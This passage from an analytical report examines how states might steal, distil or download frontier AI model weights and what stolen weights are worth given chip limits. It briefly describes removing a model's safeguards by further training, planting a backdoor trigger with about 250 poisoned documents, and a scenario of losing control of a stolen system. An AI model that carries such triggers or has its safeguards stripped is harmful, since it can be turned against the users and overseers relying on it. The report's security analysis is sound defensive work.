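By then the company would probably have released a better model. But the limit protects only the copies behind it, and the thief may find another elsewhere. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees, and estimated which attackers could use each one. From this it derived five security levels (SL), each defined by the attackers that a company at that level could probably stop.

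| Level | Attacks the company could probably stop | Independent layers of defense |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | – |
| SL2 | Moderate or untargeted efforts by professional hackers | – |
| SL3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 |

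SL4 and SL5 differ in how much effort the state makes. According to RAND, the leading states can each carry out more than 100 standard operations a year but give top priority to only a handful. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers at the highest level as having expertise years ahead of anything publicly known.

To reach SL5, a company would have to keep its weights on a network with no outside connection, except for the copies that serve users. It would also have to supervise everyone who entered the room holding the weights and accept hardware and software only from extremely reliable suppliers. These demands conflict with the business of AI companies, which earn money by letting millions of people use a model over the internet. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security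 agencies. Thiergart and colleagues published a first version of a detailed standard for it in May 2026.

The experts largely agreed on the lower levels but not on what would stop a state. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation. Outsiders can't easily settle this, because states keep such operations secret.

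States can also try repeatedly. RAND notes that they develop reusable tools, so each further attack costs them much less than the first. Its estimates are for a single operation, but as with a Soviet blueprint, one success in many attempts is enough.

Theft may suit North Korea especially well because it already has the hackers but would struggle to import and power a cluster of 10,000 H100s. RAND cites a 2015 allegation that the country spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations. That is at least as much as the servers for such a cluster would cost at the prices Russia's suppliers charged.

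### How well do the leading companies protect their weights?

Outside assessments put the leading American companies at about SL3. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* describes a December 2026 Financial Times report that security reviews placed Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level three of five. Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* reaches a similar conclusion about frontier AI companies in general.

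Anthropic's own account is consistent with this. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the company's report, explains that Anthropic's safeguards for weights are meant to stop criminals, activist hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that combine several previously unknown software flaws. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, so their exclusion may be one reason to place Anthropic just below that level.

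The company lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing traffic and a requirement that two people approve access to the weights. It blacked out its caveats about six of them without saying which six. The redactions deny attackers useful information, but they also prevent outsiders from judging how well the controls work.

Anthropic's 2026 safety policy recommends SL4 for the industry, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. AI Lab Watch, a critic of the companies, found that an earlier Google DeepMind policy recommended roughly SL4 only once AI systems had largely replaced humans in AI research. Even a company that reached SL4 would remain exposed to a state that made stealing its weights a top priority.

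Anthropic expects weight theft to become a bigger problem. Its models run in a growing number of data centers, some less secure than others, and attackers are improving faster than defenses. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) warns that AI lets attackers work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources. The company also expects stricter customer checks and better defenses against distillation to make theft comparatively more attractive. Chip controls could have the same effect, since they make it harder for a state to train its own model.

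### Has a state already stolen frontier weights?

No state has been publicly confirmed to have stolen a model's weights. RAND counts at least one leading model, and arguably two, whose weights leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. But anyone could download those weights from the internet, while a state would have good reason to keep a stolen model to itself.

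More recent incidents exposed other things:

- In 2023 a hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology, according to Attack Surface AI.
- In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors at data-labeling companies had obtained a key to some of its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that one of these was Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability, which was within their reach for about two weeks. They could use the model but did not get its weights.
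- On October 9, 2026, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had gained access to weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026). The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty.
- Also in October, the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) reports that they reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customer contact details but no weights, and said Cathedral had overstated the risk.

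These incidents suggest that weights are harder to reach than a company's messages or business records. But none is known to have been a state operation aimed at the weights, so they don't show what a state could do.

The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened. Many national security experts told RAND that the public never learned of the vast majority of major state attacks they knew about. If each theft had a 20 percent chance of becoming public, the chance that three thefts would all stay secret is

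0.8^3 = 51 percent.

If the American accusations described below are true, Chinese AI companies go to great lengths to question American models through disguised accounts. They would have much less need to do so if they already had the weights, so this is another clue that they don't. An intelligence service could still have stolen a model and kept it for its own use rather than risk exposure by sharing it.

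### Stealing the methods

A state could also steal the algorithms and training methods behind a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 ways of doing this. Methods are harder to protect than weights because they exist in code, documents and researchers' heads. A spy can learn some of them from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. A hidden recorder like the one alleged at OpenAI might well capture an important idea, even though it could not copy terabytes of weights.

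The main defense is to divide knowledge among employees so that few people know a complete method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five security levels for methods as well. Protection against the most capable states could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting of staff, and limits on travel and remote work. Such protection would also slow research, because scientists could no longer discuss ideas freely.

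Stolen methods help most when a state already has many chips. The estimates of algorithmic progress cited earlier suggest that a laboratory a year behind could use them to get the same result with between a third and a sixth of the chips. China has enough chips to benefit, but Russia, Iran and North Korea probably do not, so finished weights would be more useful to them. But stolen weights fall behind as new models come out, while a laboratory can keep using a stolen method to train its later models.

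### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation uses only the stronger model's answers, so it requires no break-in. On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens in millions of interactions since at least late 2024.

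The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists accusations against each company. Moonshot allegedly collected millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT models, and Z.AI allegedly collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. The agencies describe fraudulent accounts and resellers that hid where requests came from. They also say DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost excludes what it spent on data obtained this way.

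OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax earlier in the year, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns* reports that the Chinese embassy called the charge "pure slander" when the White House repeated it in an April memo. An embassy spokesman called the September advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies answered requests for comment. The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness," which accuses the government of tolerating them, not directing them.

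The method is cheap. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, 10 billion tokens would cost $250,000, less than one server with eight H100s. But they amount to only about

10 billion × 4 bytes = 40 gigabytes,

or 2 percent of the size of a two-terabyte model. File size is a crude measure of knowledge, but it hints at why distillation yields less than theft. The answers show how the model responds to the questions someone asked, while the weights determine how it responds to any question. The copier also needs a capable model to start from and chips to train it.

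A model's owner also keeps some control over distillation, because it can close suspicious accounts, refuse dangerous requests and hide the model's reasoning. A thief with the weights can run the model without monitoring and try to remove its refusals.

Anthropic shortens and rewrites some of the text its best public model produces while working, because that text is especially useful for training. The company tested this defense by training other models on transcripts from its service. According to rud.is, the defense clearly reduced what those models gained in coding and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic calls its defenses "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

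### Downloading a published model

A state can also download a good model instead of stealing one. Raschka estimates that the best published weights are only about three months behind the best public closed model, so Russia, Iran or North Korea can gain a lot this way with no effort.

China gains less from downloading open-weight models because many of the best ones are already Chinese. Researchers quoted in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* say that China's embrace of open-weight models is helping it close the gap with the United States. Stealing weights could give China the closed models that are still ahead, including those that American companies have not released.

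### The end of the export control on weights

In January 2025 BIS created ECCN 4E091, a control category for the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Exporting these weights to any country would have required a license, with a presumption of denial, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). The rule had large exceptions. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* notes that companies from the United States and certain allies could still export weights, except to arms-embargoed countries. The category also excluded published weights and the weights of closed models weaker than the best published ones.

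BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It formally removed the category in November 2026, in a rule that also restricted remote access to chips, as Morrison Foerster explains.

The removal makes little difference to a thief, who would not have applied for a license anyway. Hacking and stealing trade secrets remain crimes in the United States. The removal matters more for legal transfers. The 2025 rule would have set strict security conditions for storing the most advanced American weights abroad. Now that those conditions are also gone, an American company that runs its model in a foreign data center has more freedom to decide how well to protect the copy there.

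The US government can still restrict individual models, as it did in 2026 with Anthropic's most advanced ones. The old category might have missed many of the models worth stealing, since most Claude models released in 2026 fell below its threshold.

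## What are stolen weights worth to a state short of chips?

Stolen weights save a state the compute needed to develop a model, but not the compute needed to run it. A chip shortage therefore makes theft more attractive relative to training, because the state may be unable to train a similar model at all. But the shortage also makes the stolen model less useful, because the state can run fewer copies of it.

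### How much compute does theft save?

A state that develops its own model has to divide its compute among experiments, the final training run and inference. A state that steals the weights can skip the training run and most of the experiments, leaving nearly all its chips for inference. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) points out that a thief may be able to use the full model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train.

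Experiments account for most of the saving. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs made up 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The shares at two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3 and 22.6 percent. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 2.9 million chip-days on H100s. If that is a tenth of the total, developing the model takes

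2.9 million ÷ 10% = 29 million chip-days,

or 79,000 H100s for a year.

The table applies this to three stocks of chips. A small state might assemble 1,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). SemiAnalysis estimates that DeepSeek had a little under 30,000. Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China through 2025 is 660,000.

| Stock (H100e) | Time for the final run | Time for the run and experiments | Chip-days that theft frees in a year |
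|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 years | 79 years | 0.4 million (all of them) |
| 30,000 | 97 days | 2.6 years | 11 million (all of them) |
| 660,000 | 4 days | 44 days | 29 million (12%) |

A state with either of the smaller chip stocks could not finish training a comparable model within a year. Without theft it would have no such model to run, so theft makes its whole capacity useful. A state with 660,000 H100e gains the most chip time from theft but needs it least.

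With 30,000 H100e, a state that already knew the right methods could train the model in about three months, so stealing the methods would be almost as good as stealing the weights. Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the frontier may need fewer experiments because they can learn from the leaders. MiniMax's figures fit this idea but Z.ai's do not, and three companies are too few to settle the question. At MiniMax's ratio, a state with 30,000 H100e would need 14 months instead of 2.6 years.

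Counting only the chip time saved understates what China could gain from stolen weights. China can already train large models, so the main attraction of theft is getting a better model than its own developers can make.

### The smallest useful installation

Suppose a stolen model has 2 trillion weights at 8 bits each. It fills 2 terabytes. A server with eight 80-gigabyte H100s holds 640 gigabytes, so four servers hold

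4 × 640 = 2,560 gigabytes.

The remaining 560 gigabytes can store the text the model is working on. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates that Kimi K2.6, a published Chinese model, needs about 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens. At that rate the four servers have room for 2,000 short conversations.

The 32 chips would cost $1.1 million at the price of the servers that went to Russia through India, or $1.6 million on China's black market. They need about 45 kilowatts of power. Chinese universities and research institutes bought more than 32 restricted chips in the six months of procurement records that C4ADS examined. If the thief compressed the weights to 4 bits each, perhaps with some loss of quality, two servers would be enough.

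### How many copies could each stock run?

Epoch AI estimated how much text the world's 3.4 million newest Nvidia chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a model with 1 trillion 4-bit weights. It calibrated the estimate against 111 test runs and assumed that every user receives at least 35 tokens a second. The chips could produce 20 billion tokens a second if each request contained 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million if each contained 128,000. AI agents often need long inputs because they have to refer to code, documents and their own earlier steps.

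The 3.4 million chips equal about 8.5 million H100e. The invented model is four times the size of Kimi in bytes, so assume that it runs at a quarter of the speed. With the longest inputs, one H100e can then support

500 million ÷ 8.5 million ÷ 4 ÷ 35 = 0.42 copies.

| Stock (H100e) | Copies, 8,000-token inputs | Copies, 25,000-token inputs | Copies, 128,000-token inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 540 | 160 | 13 |
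| 1,000 | 17,000 | 5,000 | 420 |
| 30,000 | 500,000 | 150,000 | 13,000 |
| 660,000 | 11 million | 3.3 million | 280,000 |

These figures are probably too high for a state that has mostly older chips. The newest Nvidia systems link 72 chips in one rack, while an H100 server links eight. Artificial Analysis tested how many coding agents different systems can serve and found that Blackwell systems serve many more than systems from the H100's generation. The H100e doesn't reflect this difference, so Jason Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) also accounts for memory and the connections between chips.

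The best closed models may also need much more hardware to run than Kimi. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents using frontier models. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, calculate that the same hardware could support about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro. On these figures, a frontier agent needs 11 to 58 times as much hardware as one using DeepSeek V4 Pro.

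### Which uses need many copies?

Studying a stolen model takes one installation. Engineers can test what the model can do, look for weaknesses and prepare defenses against it.

Hacking also requires few copies of a model. *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026), testimony to a US congressional commission, describes a Chinese attacker who linked about twenty AI models to attack real targets. The techniques were ordinary, but the AI could try many of them. Twenty copies with the longest inputs would need about 48 H100e, so a state with 1,000 H100e could run about twenty such campaigns at once. Lohn cautions that the danger of AI greatly increasing China's hacking ability is so far "more hypothetical than realized."

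A weapons laboratory could do a lot with a few hundred copies of the stolen model. An agent that runs day and night works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as long as a full-time employee, so the 420 copies that 1,000 H100e can support would work as many hours as about 1,800 people. Beyond some point, more copies would add little because the laboratory would have to wait for test facilities and materials.

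Even all 660,000 H100e could not supply a large country with AI labor. With long inputs, they would provide the working hours of about 1.2 million people, while Li and Bye cite an estimate of 100 million knowledge workers in the United States alone. Hours are only a rough measure, because agents can work faster than people.

Automated AI research is the most demanding use of stolen weights. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* describes a hypothetical leading company that uses 6 percent of its compute to run about a million AI researchers, each producing 500 words a second. Together they would generate at least 500 million tokens a second, while the 660,000 H100e would generate 10 million with long inputs. This comparison exaggerates the gap because the forecast assumes specialized chips and more efficient models. But the company would also have the other 94 percent of its compute for experiments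 and other work, whereas a state that used all its chips to run the stolen model would have none left for experiments.

### Why long reasoning makes chips matter more

Many models give better answers if they write out a long chain of reasoning first. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that this lowers the value of stolen weights, because the thief still has to pay for the reasoning. For each token, training takes about three times as many operations as inference. The share of a model's lifetime compute that theft of the weights saves, leaving out experiments, is therefore

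3D ÷ (3D + T),

where D is the number of tokens in training and T the number the model processes in use. Ord gives 10 trillion as a typical value of D. If the thief wants a billion answers of 1,000 tokens each, T is 1 trillion and theft saves 97 percent. If each answer takes 100,000 tokens, theft saves only 23 percent.

How well a model performs can depend heavily on the compute available when it is used. AlphaGo Zero, a program that Google DeepMind built to play the board game Go, reached a rating of 5,185, far above the best human players, when it searched through thousands of possible continuations. Without the search, the same weights reached 3,055, about the level of a human professional. A thief who lacked the compute for the search would get only that weaker performance.

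But developers can also use long reasoning to create training data, so that the next model learns to give the better answer without writing out all the steps. If this works, the weights capture more of the benefit of the developer's inference compute, and stealing them becomes more valuable. Ord expects companies to combine the two approaches, so the net effect on the value of theft is uncertain.

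### How quickly does a stolen model lose value?

CAISI measured an eight-month Chinese lag in its tests of DeepSeek V4. If that lag stayed constant, an American model that Chinese spies stole on its release day would start eight months ahead of the best Chinese model and lose a month of that lead every month. If they needed three months to copy the weights and get the model running, they would have five months of the lead left.

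An unreleased model is a bigger prize. Suppose the spies steal it six months before its release and can use it at once. Chinese developers would need 14 months to match it. If the benefit in each month is proportional to the remaining lead, the total is half the square of the initial lead:

- stolen at release: 8² ÷ 2 = 32
- stolen six months earlier: 14² ÷ 2 = 98

Stealing the model six months earlier triples its value. Another reason to steal a model early, according to Lohn, is to learn what it can do. When he testified in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos was not on general release, and China had no way to test it without stealing it.

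The saving in compute shrinks as well. Ord cites an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls fourfold each year. After eight months, it would be

4^(−8/12) = 40 percent

of what it was at the start.

Stolen weights hold their value longer for some uses than for others. A model that can help design a missile is just as good at it two years later, but one that finds software flaws loses its advantage as defenders use newer models to find and fix the same flaws. Lohn notes that this loss can be slow, because many operators delay installing fixes or cannot easily restart their systems.

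The chips that run the stolen model also fall behind. According to Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold that year, while its compute grew 2.6-fold. A state that bought no new chips in such a year would end it with 38 percent of its former share of world compute, but only 22 percent of its former share of the capacity to run agents.

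### What the weights do not contain

Stolen weights come without the training data, the training code or the experience of the people who made the model. Lohn compares this to copying advanced chipmaking machines, which are hard to build even from stolen designs and take decades of experience to keep running. He warns that companies are now writing down more of their developers' know-how so AI agents can use it, which makes it easier to steal.

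A thief can still train the model further, for example to remove its safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that thieves would not face the legal and commercial pressures that encourage companies to release their models safely. The state could also adapt the model to its own language or to military documents with little computing power.

The thief could also use the stolen model to train a smaller one that needs less compute to run. With short inputs, 1,000 H100e could generate a trillion tokens of training text in about 20 days. Training a model that uses 36 billion weights per token, like Sberbank's GigaChat 3 Ultra, on that text would take another six days. Ordinary distillation through disguised accounts leaves Chinese developers' own chips free for other work, as CNAS points out, because American data centers generate the text. But the model's developer can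 close those accounts, while it can't cut off access to stolen weights.

The smaller model would be a cheaper imitation, and surpassing the original would take new data and methods. AlphaGo Zero started from random moves and improved by repeatedly learning from its own search. Ord describes how a language model might do the same in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the results, but warned in 2025 that the process might soon stall.

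AI-run research could reduce the number of experiments, but the state would still need chips for the rest. Suppose that stolen models working as researchers halved the number of experiments by choosing them better. Developing the next 10^26 FLOP model would then take 16 million chip-days instead of 29 million, not counting the chips that run those models. That is 24 days for a state with 660,000 H100e, a year and a half for one with 30,000, and 44 years for one with 1,000. China could therefore build on stolen weights, while a small state could use them but would have to steal again to keep up.

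### Do chip controls encourage theft?

Suppose better enforcement cut a state's chip stock from 660,000 H100e to 66,000. The table shows how many chips, on average over the first year, the state would have for running a model of this class.

| Stock (H100e) | State develops its own model | State steals the model |
|---|---|---|
| 660,000 | 581,000 | 660,000 |
| 66,000 | 0 | 66,000 |

With 66,000 H100e, development alone would take more than 14 months. Theft adds a similar number of chips in both rows, 79,000 and 66,000, but going from nothing to 66,000 is worth much more than going from 581,000 to 660,000, because a state will use its first copies for its most important tasks. Controls therefore increase the incentive to steal most when they leave a state with too few chips to train a model but plenty to run one. If they cut the stock further, to 1,000, the state still cannot train a model,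 and it gains less from theft because it can run few copies.

The controls also limit the damage if theft succeeds, since a state with a tenth of the chips can run a tenth as many copies of the model. This limit matters a great deal for using AI across an economy or in AI research, but little for hacking or weapons work. A state can do much of that work with a few dozen to a few hundred chips, so the AI companies' security is almost the only barrier to it.

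For large-scale uses, chip controls and weight security support each other. If security is poor, a state that cannot train a model can get around the controls by stealing one. China could also train more and larger models of its own without the controls, so protecting American weights would achieve less.

Published arguments differ on how important it is to secure model weights. Ord expects it to become less important if running models takes ever more compute. *AI Emergency Preparedness* treats weights as particularly critical to protect, and describes a scenario in which a state deploys a powerful stolen system without proper safeguards and people lose control of it. A chip shortage would limit the number of copies at first but might not prevent this loss of control. These positions are compatible because Ord is mainly concerned with large-scale use.

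Controls that encourage theft may still be worthwhile if the thief ends up with much less than it would have had without the controls. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) responds similarly to the claim that controls backfire by spurring Chinese innovation, arguing that they can still help maintain the American lead.

Lohn doubts that Beijing badly wants American models. In his view, American companies are racing to build the most capable system, while China wants to spread cheap models that are good enough for most purposes. Beijing also blocks American AI services and may fear that their developers have hidden something in the models. Studies have shown that 250 documents in the training data can be enough to plant a trigger that changes a model's behavior. A stolen copy would contain any such trigger, so an army has good reason not to rely on stolen models.

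### When published models make theft pointless

A state with 66,000 H100e and no model of its own can download one and run it on all its chips. Stealing a model would then help only as far as the stolen model is better than the best one available to download. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put that gap at four months, slightly more than in October 2025. CAISI's figure of eight months is for DeepSeek V4, which anyone can also download. If spies needed three months to get a newly released model running, its advantage would last one month on Epoch AI's figure or five on CAISI's.

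The abandoned American export control on weights followed the same logic in exempting closed models weaker than the best open ones. *The Open Weight Paradox* argues that the rule ended up exempting most of the weights it was meant to control, but guarding those models from foreign states would have achieved little if the states could download better ones.

States that can download open-weight models still have an incentive to steal a private model that is far ahead of them, especially one with unusual hacking ability. If the companies that make the best open-weight models kept their next versions private, a stolen model would keep its advantage longer, and theft would become more attractive to every state that had relied on downloads.
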